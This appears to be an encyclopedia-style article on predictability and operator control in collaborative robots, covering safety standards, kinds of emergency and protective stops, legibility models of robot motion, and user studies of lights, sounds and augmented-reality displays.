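# Predictability and Operator Control in Robots That Work Alongside People

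## Hazards, roles and kinds of stop

Predictability and operator control help make it safe for people to work near a moving robot. A robot is predictable if people nearby can tell in advance what it will do. Operator control means that a particular person commands the robot and can halt it or call off its task. Both matter most where robots and people share a space, as when an industrial arm passes parts to an assembler, a wheeled robot carries bins through a warehouse, or a humanoid lifts boxes beside a packing line.

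In the older arrangement, the robot cell, a fence keeps people out while the robot runs. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, safety devices can stop the robot when someone enters. People outside the fence don't have to predict where the arm will move, and nobody is under the load when it stops suddenly. Without the fence, other measures have to protect people. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2024), the final draft of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rules for robot installations, covers hand-guided control (a person leads the arm by hand), speed and separation monitoring (the robot slows or stops as someone comes closer) and power and force limiting (any contact stays below fixed limits of force and pressure).

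ISO avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" because, in its view, only a whole application can be collaborative. In ISO's examples, an arm is harmless when its gripper holds a box of paper tissues but hazardous when it holds a hot metal bolt.

Three failures recur when people work beside robots. The first is that a person misjudges the robot's next movement. For example, an assembler reaches left because the arm has gone right all morning, but this time it goes left. The second is that two people each believe they are in control, such as when a technician halts a robot to clear a jam and a colleague at another panel sees it idle and starts it. The third is a stop that creates a new danger. Cutting the power can drop a load on someone's foot, leave a hand pinned under a gripper, or topple a robot that needs power to stay upright.

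The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has provisions against all of these. A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why". Using one control position must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process quickly and "without creating additional risks". Nothing the machine holds may fall when the power or the network connection fails. Makers must take account of both the risk of contact and the psychological stress of working near the machine.

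### Observability, predictability and directability

Research on teamwork provides a vocabulary for the first two failures. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for designing robots that work with people on joint activities, in which what each party does depends on what the other does. A dependency is hard if the task requires it, as when a robot cannot lift a crate alone, and soft if it only makes the work go better, as with a warning to watch one's step. Managing one dependency often creates another. In the paper's example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way then needs a means of telling the dog where to go.

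They ask designers to provide for three properties:

- **Observability**: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, task and surroundings, visible to the others.
- **Predictability**: each party's actions are predictable enough that the others can rely on them when they plan their own.
- **Directability**: each party can direct the behaviour of the others and can take direction from them.

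A robot can be observable, predictable or directable without being all three. A light that shows "running" makes a robot's status observable but doesn't show how it will move next. A machine that repeats the same cycle all day is highly predictable, but it is barely directable if its only stop button is on the far side of the room. Johnson and colleagues point to a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which all three properties were missing. Scientists working with a distant robot in a desert could not watch it carry out their commands, did not understand why it made certain decisions, and had no authority over some of its actions.

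Too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so in coactive design the designer aims for enough of each property to support the task's dependencies. "Predictability" in coactive design also covers both movement that matches what an observer already expects and movement from which an observer can work out an unknown goal. Researchers on robot motion treat these as separate properties.

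The scheme has limits as a guide to safety. It was illustrated with the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries directed disaster-response robots through three tasks in simulation, so nobody stood next to the robots. None of the three properties deals with stops that create a new danger. For example, a perfectly directable robot cuts its power on command, but may then fall on the person who gave the command.

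### Operators, supervisors and bystanders

An operator is a person assigned to start, monitor and direct the robot. A supervisor oversees one or more robots, often remotely. A bystander is near the robot but has no assigned role in its task, and often has no training. A person's role depends on the task, so someone operating one robot arm can be a bystander to the arm next to it.

Operators, supervisors and bystanders differ in what they can see and do. The operator usually knows the current task and has a stop control within reach. A supervisor may know the schedule for a whole fleet but see the floor only through the robots' cameras, which may miss a cleaner behind a pallet. A bystander knows neither the task nor the schedule, and may not know where the stop button is or whether they are allowed to press it.

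Standards and laws define these roles differently, which causes confusion. In ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the companion standard on the robot itself, "operators" are the people allowed into an industrial workplace, all of them working adults. A packer who walks past the arm on the way to lunch is therefore an operator under the standard, though most people would call the packer a bystander. The European Parliament and Council's Machinery Regulation requires planned actions to be communicated to operators, but its requirements for other exposed people are more limited. If nobody at the controls can check that the danger zone is empty, and the machine cannot block its own start while someone is inside, the regulation requires an audible or visible warning before the machine starts, with time for people to get clear or prevent the start.

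### Kinds of stop

The stops on a robot differ in who or what triggers them and in what becomes of the task.

A person triggers an **emergency stop** to avert or end a danger, and it overrides all other commands. The Machinery Regulation requires the device to work in every operating mode. Once someone has pressed it, the stop command holds until a person deliberately releases the device. Releasing it may allow a restart but must not cause one. The Regulation also requires the emergency stop to back up other safeguards rather than replace them, and it exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

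A safety function triggers a **protective stop** automatically, for example when a laser scanner detects a leg inside a protected zone. This can happen many times in a shift on a busy floor. Depending on the design, the robot resumes once the person has left or waits for someone to reset it.

A **pause** halts the robot but keeps the task, so that the robot can resume it. A **cancel** is a command to abandon the task, and it may require further movement before the robot is at rest. For example, a robot carrying a full tray has to put it down somewhere first. Confusing the kinds of stop is dangerous. Someone who pauses a robot and believes the task is over may be standing in its path when it resumes, and using the emergency stop to call off a job may leave a load hanging in the air.

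Both parts of ISO 10218 list emergency, protective and normal stops as separate functions. A normal stop is the ordinary way of bringing the machine to rest. The list does not include pause or cancel, so whoever designs the robot and its installation mostly decides what the robot does when someone cancels its task.

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

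| Stop category | How the motion ends | Power to the motors afterwards | On a typical robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | Brakes clamp and the arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | The controller slows the machine to rest, then power goes off | Off | The arm slows under control, then brakes clamp |
| 2 | The controller slows the machine to rest | On | The motors hold the arm in place |

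IEC 60204-1 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, both of which end by cutting power to the motors so that the controller can no longer drive them. After a category 2 stop the motors still have power, so keeping the robot still depends on the same controller, software and sensors that may have caused the emergency. A faulty command could move the arm again while a rescuer's hands are inside it.

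The choice between category 0 and category 1 depends on the risk assessment. Category 0 relies on the least equipment, since only the switch and the brakes have to keep working. But a fast or heavy machine may travel further when its motors no longer help to slow it, and sudden braking can throw a load. Category 1 avoids these problems but requires the drives to work for a moment longer. Both are hazardous on a robot that balances actively, because both end with the power off.

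Category 2 is still suitable for a pause. It is also suitable for a protective stop if a further safety function, monitored standstill, checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. The European Parliament and Council make the same distinction without using category numbers. A normal stop ends with the energy supply cut off. An "operational stop" may leave the power on, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

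### Safety functions and performance levels

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. In the laser scanner example, the function consists of the scanner detecting the leg, a safety controller evaluating the signal, and a switch removing power from the motors. If any part fails, the person is at greater risk. A route planner that steers around people is a safety function only if the design relies on it to reduce a risk, and then somebody has to show how often it fails.

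ISO 13849-1, the standard on the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest), based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous here if the function does not act when someone needs it. The performance level depends on the quality of the components, whether a second channel can take over when one fails, and how many faults the system's self-tests catch.

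At level *d*, which is common for robots, the probability of failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the higher rate, a robot running continuously would have one such failure about every 114 years, and a thousand robots would together have about nine a year. A failure would hurt someone only if a person were in the way before a check or repair caught the fault.

The grade measures only reliability. A scanner whose protected zone is too short for the robot's stopping distance can reach level *e* and still fail to protect anyone. The calculation also leaves out needless stops, which count as safe failures. Counting them as safe is usually reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, but doubtful for a humanoid on a staircase.

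### Which rules apply, and since when

ISO standards are voluntary, though customers and regulators who ask for certification can make them hard to avoid. EU regulations are binding.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO published the current edition of Part 1, which covers the robot, in February 2025. The current edition of Part 2, which covers the finished installation, is also from 2025, and both replace 2011 editions. They include most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification on collaborative applications, and add cybersecurity requirements. They apply to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ANSI gives service robots in places open to the public, consumer products and medical uses as examples of what Part 2 does not cover, so it does not apply to a delivery robot in a hotel lobby.

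Robots that must balance have no safety standard of their own yet. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not address industrial sites. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs, wheels or arms they have.

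In a talk that ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade group A3, said that choice was made because the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is. She said the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft, open for comment and still subject to change. Its scope excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under a human's control, so it would not cover a humanoid operated purely by remote control. ISO plans a second part on installations.

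The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike ISO 10218, it protects consumers as well as workers, though it exempts, among other things, machines built for military or police purposes and research machines in temporary laboratory use. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, did not change the starting date. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Irish government paper of 3 August, confirms this. The amendment requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. These requirements will apply only to machines in which AI performs a safety function and which already fall under the Regulation's rules on third-party assessment. The British government expects few products to meet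 both conditions at present.

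## Robot motion that shows where it is going

The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to communicate what they are going to do. They can use lights, speech or projected paths, but a packer reaching into the same bin as a robot arm is looking at the bin, and she mostly sees the robot as a moving arm. She may be able to tell from this motion which item the arm is heading for. How early she can tell depends on how the robot's software plans the movement. Most planners search for a short, smooth path that avoids collisions, and on such a path the goal can stay unclear until the gripper has almost reached it.

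### From goal to action and from action to goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that people watching a robot make two inferences, and that motion which helps with one can hinder the other. They drew on psychologists' work on how people interpret actions. Someone who knows that a colleague wants coffee expects him to pour beans into the grinder, which is an inference from goal to action. Someone who sees him pour the beans concludes that he wants coffee, which is an inference from action to goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define a property of motion for each inference:

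- **Predictable motion** matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.
- **Legible motion** lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People scribble lecture notes by habit and with little effort, but write more carefully in a letter a friend has to read.

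If the robot has only one plausible goal, the movement people expect is also legible. If it has several, expected and legible movement can conflict. Suppose two bottles stand side by side and the arm reaches straight for the right-hand one. For the first half of the reach, the movement looks much like a reach for the left-hand bottle. If the arm swings out to the right first, an onlooker can tell sooner which bottle it is reaching for, but the movement is no longer the direct reach most people would expect.

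Which property matters more therefore depends on whether the observer already knows the robot's goal. An operator who has just sent the arm to fetch the right-hand bottle knows it, so an exaggerated reach adds nothing and may look like a fault. A bystander doesn't know the goal and so has more to gain from legible motion.

### The probability of a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. They measure inefficiency with a cost function, C, which could be the length of the path or a measure that also penalises fast or jerky movement. They score a path's predictability as exp(−C), so the path with the lowest cost is the most predictable, and predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises.

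For legibility, suppose the robot has moved from its start S to its present position Q. The probability that an observer assigns to a goal G is

P(G | S→Q) = P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)]) ÷ Z

C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V(Q→G) is the lowest cost of continuing from Q to the goal, and V(S→G) is the lowest cost of going directly from the start to the goal. P(G) is the prior, meaning how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

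The term in square brackets is the size of the detour, which is how much more effort the robot will have used by the time it reaches G than if it had gone there directly. A larger detour makes it less likely that G is the robot's goal.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. To judge how likely a goal is given the path, the observer considers how likely the path would be if the robot had that goal. An exact calculation would sum over every way the robot could finish the movement, but Dragan and Srinivasa approximate this sum using only the most efficient way.

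To score a whole movement, they average the probability of the true goal over its duration and give early moments more weight:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

One possible weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. With this weight, the first half of the movement counts for three quarters of the score.

### A worked example

Suppose the cost is the path length in metres and both goals are equally likely beforehand. The robot starts at (0, 0). The first goal, which is the true one, is at (3, 4) and the second is at (−3, 4), so each is 5 m from the start.

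| First metre of the movement | Detour if heading for the first goal | Detour if heading for the second goal | Probability of the first goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the first goal, to (0.6, 0.8) | 0 m | 0.82 m | 0.69 |
| Sideways, to (1, 0) | 0.47 m | 1.66 m | 0.77 |

The value in the top row is 1 divided by 1.44, which is the sum of exp(−0) = 1 for the first goal and exp(−0.82) ≈ 0.44 for the second. Starting sideways lengthens the robot's path from 5 m to about 5.47 m, or roughly 9%, but an observer can be more confident about its goal after the first metre. If the robot moves at constant speed and goes straight to the goal after the sideways metre, its legibility score for the whole movement is about 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the direct path.

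The benefit of the sideways start depends on how strictly the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. For someone who minds every wasted metre five times as much, the two probabilities in the table become 0.98 and more than 0.99, so the sideways start adds almost nothing. The benefit also depends on scale. Halving every distance in the example lowers the probability for the straight start from 0.69 to 0.60. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise found that a robot must exaggerate its motion more when the goals are nearer to it or closer together.

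### How much exaggeration is too much

One weakness of the formula is that the cost of the path so far cancels out of the comparison, because it is the same whichever goal the robot has. Suppose the robot in the example travelled 10 m sideways before turning back. The model would give the first goal a probability above 0.99, even though the trip would be more than three and a half times as long as the direct one. A real onlooker would probably decide that the robot had broken down or had some other goal, but the model does not allow for either possibility.

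Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by limiting the cost of the whole path, C ≤ β. They call the set of paths within this limit a trust region, because the model is only trustworthy there. The planner starts from the most predictable path and changes it in small steps, each raising the legibility score while keeping the cost within β. The optimisation produces the sideways bend that animators have long used to make a character's intention clear, without anyone having to program the planner to exaggerate.

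The planner may also steer the arm closer to an obstacle. When Dragan and Srinivasa penalised paths for coming near obstacles, the legible path still ran much closer to one than the predictable path did, because that route made it easier to tell which of the two goals the arm was heading for. If the obstacle is a person, exaggerating the motion to make the goal clearer can bring the arm closer to them. Any limit on how close the arm may come must therefore apply regardless of the legibility score.

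### Whether people infer the goal earlier

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the difference between predictable and legible motion by showing videos to 432 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. In each video, one of three characters reached for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human whose head the researchers had cropped out so that gaze would not reveal the target. Each character had a predictable and a legible version of the reach.

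Participants who knew the robot's goal drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot's path matched their drawing. Participants who didn't know the goal stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. A correct guess scored more the earlier it came, and a wrong guess scored zero.

The predictable reach matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The legible reach scored 6.75 for speed and correctness, against 5.73 for the predictable one and about 2.5 for guessing at random. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the type of path explained about 2% of the variation in each measure. The differences may have been small because the two paths were similar, with model legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63 for HERB.

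HERB was also the exception on predictability, since people did not find its direct reach any closer to what they expected. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people without technical backgrounds how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would come round from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formula needs a single cost function for "the observer", but these five people did not share one. The problem is likely to be worse for robots with less humanlike bodies, because people have less experience to base expectations on.

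A second experiment tested the trust region. Of 320 participants, 297 gave usable answers. Each watched the dot follow one of seven paths, from the most predictable path up to one with a ceiling of β = 320. Legibility rose with the ceiling at first, and every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the most predictable one. Average legibility peaked at β = 40 but did not fall significantly beyond that, which Dragan and Srinivasa had not expected.

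They suspected that their measure missed confusion in the middle of the movement, because most people who saw the extreme paths stopped the video either very early or right at the end. They showed the first half of the movement to 90 more people and asked them to guess the goal, rate their confidence, and rate how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither object. People who saw the β = 40 path were more confident than those who saw the β = 320 path, and believed much less strongly that the robot was heading for neither object. So the ceiling is useful, but its value has to come from tests with people because the formula doesn't supply it. A value of 40 for a dot on a screen doesn't carry over to a welding arm.

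Viewers in these experiments watched a slowed-down video (28 seconds long in the second experiment), chose between two possible goals, and had no other task. The results are good evidence that a robot's path can reveal its goal earlier, but they provide little evidence of how much warning a worker gets when the whole reach takes two seconds.

### Clutter and viewing angle

A third object can undo the benefit of exaggeration. If the worked example also had an object at (5, 4), to the right of the true goal, the sideways start would lower the probability of the true goal from 0.42 for the straight start to 0.39, and the new object would become the most likely goal, at 0.49. Dragan and Srinivasa note that when the true goal is the middle of three, the most legible path is the predictable one, because a bend to either side suggests a neighbouring goal.

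Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, tested crowded scenes with real robots. Forty participants stood in front of Baxter robots, two-armed machines about the size of a person, and watched them reach for objects. One table held five objects in a row, and the other held 20, many of them bunched together. The robot stopped partway, and participants ranked up to five guesses about its target. The researchers measured how far the guessed objects were from the correct one.

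They compared an established legible planner by Bodden and colleagues with a new one of their own, which treats the target as attracting the gripper and all other objects as repelling it. Both planners did significantly worse on the crowded table. The new planner did better than the old one there, but the two were equally good with five objects, so a test on a tidy table would not have revealed the difference. The crowded table differed in both the number of objects and their spacing, so it is unclear from the experiment which made the planners do worse. Parts bins and packing tables are more like the crowded table than the tidy one.

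Viewing angle matters because a person sees a three-dimensional movement from one side. A sideways bend is obvious from across the table, but someone standing in line with it sees the arm come slightly nearer or move slightly away. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) showed 102 people simulated reaches towards one of four cubes from one of three angles, stopping each reach halfway. The share who correctly guessed the target changed with the angle, even though the movement was the same.

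Only two of the ten legibility models that Wallkotter and colleagues examined account for the observer's viewing angle. One projects the path into the observer's view before it computes the probabilities, and the other scores paths by asking people to guess where the robot is going. When several people are around a robot, the best path for one may be a poor one for another. According to Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues, Faria and colleagues proposed a planner in 2021 that looks for the best path for the whole group, and tested it with simulated videos of an uncluttered scene. Such a planner needs everyone's position, and it may not have the position of a bystander who has just walked in.

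### Models that disagree

Researchers usually test a new legibility model by generating its best path and comparing it with the best path from one other model. Wallkotter and colleagues instead designed eight movements of a real robot arm by hand, filmed them, and asked 640 people to guess which of three objects the arm was heading for after seeing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the movement. They then checked how closely each model's ranking of the clips matched their ranking by share of correct guesses.

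The agreement was only moderate, with rank correlations of around 0.5 (where 1 would be perfect agreement). The model that matched people best relies on human guesses, so using it takes as much work as running the experiment. Among the models that need no human guesses, a version of the one by Bodden and colleagues did best overall. Some models ranked the clips the wrong way round because their scores also reward short paths, and that reward outweighed the one for legibility.

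Dragan's model did about as well as the others on the filmed movements, but most of the other models' scores agreed more with each other than with its scores. In the simulated test, it wrongly rated a straight reach as more legible than the alternative, which made its correlation negative because the test had only two movements. Wallkotter and colleagues also used each model's published settings without tuning them to the task, and some models would probably do better with tuning.

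Legibility scores are a poor basis for certifying a robot. A planner can score highly on one model and badly on another, and neither score is a reliable substitute for asking people who stand where the workers will stand. A legibility score can help a designer choose between paths, but it is not a measure of risk.

### Motion cues during shared work

Guessing a robot's goal from a video is easier than using that guess while doing a job. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that a person and a robot did together. Her results suggest that predictability and legibility improve task performance, make the collaboration more fluent, and raise ratings such as trust and comfort. This is encouraging for productivity, but trust and comfort don't measure safety, since a person who trusts a robot more may watch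 it less.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) studied how robots that adapt their motion to the person beside them affect how smoothly the team works and how satisfied, safe, and comfortable people feel. They concluded that people respond well to such adaptation, with significant benefits for teamwork and satisfaction. However, these benefits need not come from people being able to tell where the robot is going, since a robot that keeps out of the way is easier to work with regardless.

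Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested what a robot should do when its path is about to cross a person's (*Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion*). Twenty-five participants assembled cardboard sandwiches while a robot arm poured imaginary seasoning over them. The arm either carried on even if a collision was possible, in the dominant strategies, or stopped and waited, in the submissive ones. Each strategy also had a version with a cue, in which the arm first backed off along its path for one second, as people do when they reach for the same thing.

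On a five-point scale, participants trusted the submissive arm with the cue more than the dominant arm without it (3.31 against 2.63). No other pair differed significantly. The submissive arm without the cue also averaged 3.31, so stopping probably increased trust more than backing off did. Predictability ratings were similar for all four strategies, between 3.17 and 3.25. One participant preferred the arm that did not respond to him because he could more or less tell what would happen next.

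The submissive arm with the cue also took longer to finish, at about 125 seconds compared with 80 for the dominant arm without it. Participants took about a minute in every condition. A factory manager therefore has a reason to shorten the arm's waiting, even though the workers trust it more when it waits.

Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a similar moment in a larger sample. Each of 111 participants experienced four versions of an arm that moved to avoid them. The arm either sped up or slowed down while avoiding them, and it began to do so at either a short or a long distance. Workload scores were low and did not differ significantly between the versions, but people found the arm that slowed down more hesitant, fragile, weak and rough than the one that sped up. Distance made little difference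 to most ratings.

Lopez and colleagues regard the speed profile as a strong communicative cue. But they asked participants for impressions rather than guesses about where the arm would go next, so the study doesn't show that speeding up makes motion more legible. It also points to a conflict with safety practice, because speed and separation monitoring depends on slowing down, which participants found hesitant. Designers shouldn't give up slowing down to make the arm look confident, since a faster arm hits harder if avoidance fails.

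### Whether people act on what they see

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did not find that legible motion gets people to intervene sooner. They had expected this result, which would be the most useful one for safety. Sixty participants each supervised an arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. They could grab the arm and push it to the right place whenever they saw fit. The competent arm was set to succeed in 75% of trials and the incompetent arm in 25%. The arm's motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, with ten people in each of the six combinations of competence and motion.

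| Arm and motion | Average time before a correction | Share of the path left at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, legible | 13.6 s | 16% |
| Competent, predictable | 13.5 s | 14% |
| Incompetent, legible | 14.8 s | 4% |
| Incompetent, predictable | 14.3 s | 5% |

The arm's record mattered more than its motion. People corrected the competent arm earlier and missed fewer of its failures (2.8%, against 11.3% for the incompetent arm), but they also interfered more often when it would have succeeded (9.8% against 2.0%). Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. If so, supervisors may be slower to correct the robots that fail more often.

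Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted failure. With only ten people per combination, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The task also gave legible motion less chance to help, because in half of the planned failures the arm put the shape down near the correct hole, and an exaggerated approach does little to distinguish a hit from a near miss. Even so, an early clue may not lead to an early reaction. In every row of the table, people waited on average until the arm had covered at least 84% of its path.

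The participants in that study were watching the arm, but some of Reinhardt and colleagues' participants, who had been told to do their own work quickly and precisely, said they had ignored the robot for part of the session. Even a well-chosen path can't show a worker where the arm is going if she has her back to it. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combined human-aware planning with haptic devices that communicate the robot's planned path by touch, so a worker can tell that the arm is coming without looking up.

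## Lights, sounds, displays and explanations

A worker with her back to a robot arm can't see where it is heading, and a stationary robot has no motion to interpret. Even someone watching a moving robot closely may not know what mode it is in, whether it has detected her, or why it has just stopped or changed course. A robot can convey this information and its next action through lights, sounds, speech, gaze, projected paths and augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the real scene.

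People need to react differently to information about what a robot will do and information about what it has detected. A packer who knows that the robot's arm is about to swing left can keep clear of its left side. If she knows that the robot hasn't detected her, she should stay out of its reach, whatever it is about to do.

### What people expect robots to communicate

Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, present a survey by the Humanoid Study Group of the IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards. The group put 12 open questions to specialists in human–robot interaction, experts in related fields and laypeople. It received 50 responses over a few months and sorted the answers, which ranged from a few words to several paragraphs, into themes. It also drew on interviews with 12 non-engineers in the United States about robots in daily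 life.

Respondents gave three reasons for a robot to communicate. The most common was to show what it intends to do, so that people nearby can predict its next action. Another was to report its state, including its current task, power and operating status, and any faults. The third was to show what it has perceived of its surroundings, including whether it is aware of the people there.

Many respondents suggested speech for every situation. The minimum they thought a humanoid should manage ranged from a small vocabulary of task commands, or "the communication capability of a dog", to human-level conversation. The interviewees asked for more, such as an empathetic tone and the ability to read faint facial expressions. Some of them had caregiving robots in mind, so their answers are weak evidence of what people need from a robot on a packing line.

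These answers show what people expect, which is useful to a designer because people act on their expectations, but they don't show which signals prevent injuries. Nobody in the survey had to step out of a robot's way, and someone who recommends spoken signals while sitting at a desk may not be able to hear them over a conveyor belt. The group describes the result as an indicative cross-section of opinions.

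### Lights, sounds and speech

A light can show a robot's state continuously without interrupting anyone. Respondents also suggested lights that work like a car's indicators or shine on the floor where the robot is about to go. But a light only works for people who can see it and happen to be looking.

People also have to know what the light means. A green lamp could mean that the robot is running normally and people should keep away, or that it is safe to approach. Prather and Keller mention industry's existing safety colours as a possible basis for warnings of contact, but conclude that standards may still have to define what lights mean when they signal intent or awareness. Until then, a worker who moves between robots from two manufacturers may have to learn two codes, and a visitor won't know either code.

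Lights and small displays can also give too little detail. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) summarise earlier experiments with turn signals and small displays on robots. These devices raised people's trust and confidence in the robot's actions, but did not significantly improve communication of its detailed route. This is worrying because people became more confident without learning much more about where the robot would go.

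Sounds reach people who are looking elsewhere. Survey respondents suggested a beep before each movement, as long as it doesn't tire listeners. That is hard to avoid, because an arm that picks up an item every six seconds would beep 4,800 times in an eight-hour shift, and workers would probably stop noticing. If several robots use the same tone, a listener may not know which one is about to move.

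Speech can convey more information than a beep, and people can understand it without training. A robot could say "on your left" as it passes, or ask whether it may go ahead. But noise can drown out speech, some people can't hear it, and others don't speak the language. Speech is also slow enough that a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres while giving a three-word warning.

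Combining signals helps when one fails, and Prather and Keller recommend using as many channels as possible so that people with different disabilities can follow. They also report respondents' concern that too much communication causes confusion or discomfort. Using several channels need not confuse people if they all carry the same message. A flashing lamp and a spoken "stop" reinforce each other, but if several lamps and buzzers have separate meanings, people have to work out which one matters. Guertler, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems*, list complicated exchanges of information between people and robots as a risk because they can cause stress and extra work.

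### Whether the robot has noticed someone

People often check whether a driver has seen them by looking for eye contact, and survey respondents expected something similar from humanoids. They suggested a nod, a brief look, a greeting, or a light that changes colour when the robot detects a person. None thought beeps could convey awareness. Some warned that people may feel watched if the robot keeps looking at them.

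However, a robot's gaze is ambiguous. Respondents proposed turning the head towards a person to show awareness and in the direction of the next movement to show intent. A bystander who sees the head turn towards her could conclude that the robot has seen her and will wait, when it is about to walk to where she is standing. The head also may not contain the sensors that detect people.

A "person detected" light does not show which person the robot has detected. If it comes on because of a technician on the right, a cleaner approaching from the left may think the robot has detected her. Once people rely on such a light to decide whether to step in front of the robot, designers should treat it as a safety function.

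People may also misjudge how much a robot can see. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) designed four graphics that show how far a robot sees to either side and tested them with 41 people on a shared assembly task. A marker in the task space led to the most accurate judgements, although people took longer to interpret it. Deeper eye sockets drawn on the robot's head also improved accuracy, and a manufacturer could build these into the robot so that nobody would need a headset.

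The result concerns only the robot's field of view. Someone standing outside it can infer that the cameras have missed her, but being inside it doesn't mean that the software has recognised her as a person. The delay also matters, because an accurate marker is of little use if the robot arrives before the person has interpreted it.

### Projected paths and augmented reality

A projector can draw a robot's route on the floor, where everyone nearby can see it without special equipment. This suits wheeled robots better than arms, which move above the floor. According to Rosen and colleagues, projection systems are costly to set up and need controlled lighting, and objects in the room block the light. Only a limited number of people can see three-dimensional graphics in the correct perspective.

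An ordinary monitor avoids these problems but makes the viewer look away from the robot. A tablet can overlay the planned motion on live video, but it occupies the hands and shows the scene from the camera's position. A headset leaves the hands free and shows the plan from the wearer's viewpoint.

Rosen and colleagues asked 32 novices to judge whether a Baxter robot's arm would hit blocks on a table, using a headset, a monitor or no display. Each person judged the same 14 motions in each condition, in random order. The headset, a Microsoft HoloLens, drew the arm's future positions over the real table. The monitor showed a 3D model that people could rotate with a mouse. The real arm stayed still in both display conditions. Without a display, people watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

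| | Headset | Monitor | No display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of motions judged correctly | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average time per judgement | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | Not comparable |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |

Sensitivity corrects for people who call everything a collision. It is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real collisions a person catches, F is the share of safe motions they wrongly flag, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a score of zero, and someone who catches 80% of collisions and wrongly flags 20% of safe motions scores about 1.7.

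The headset did significantly better than the monitor on all four measures. People were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no display, so showing a planned path on a screen isn't necessarily better than having people watch the robot. Rosen and colleagues report that the headset cut the time by 62%, but their averages give a reduction of 38%, because people took 62% longer with the monitor than with the headset.

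The comparison between headset and monitor is sound because the researchers alternated their order. The comparison with no display is weaker because that condition always came first, so people had already practised by the time they used the displays. The tasks also differed, since people had to stop a moving arm when they had no display but could judge a plan at leisure when they had one.

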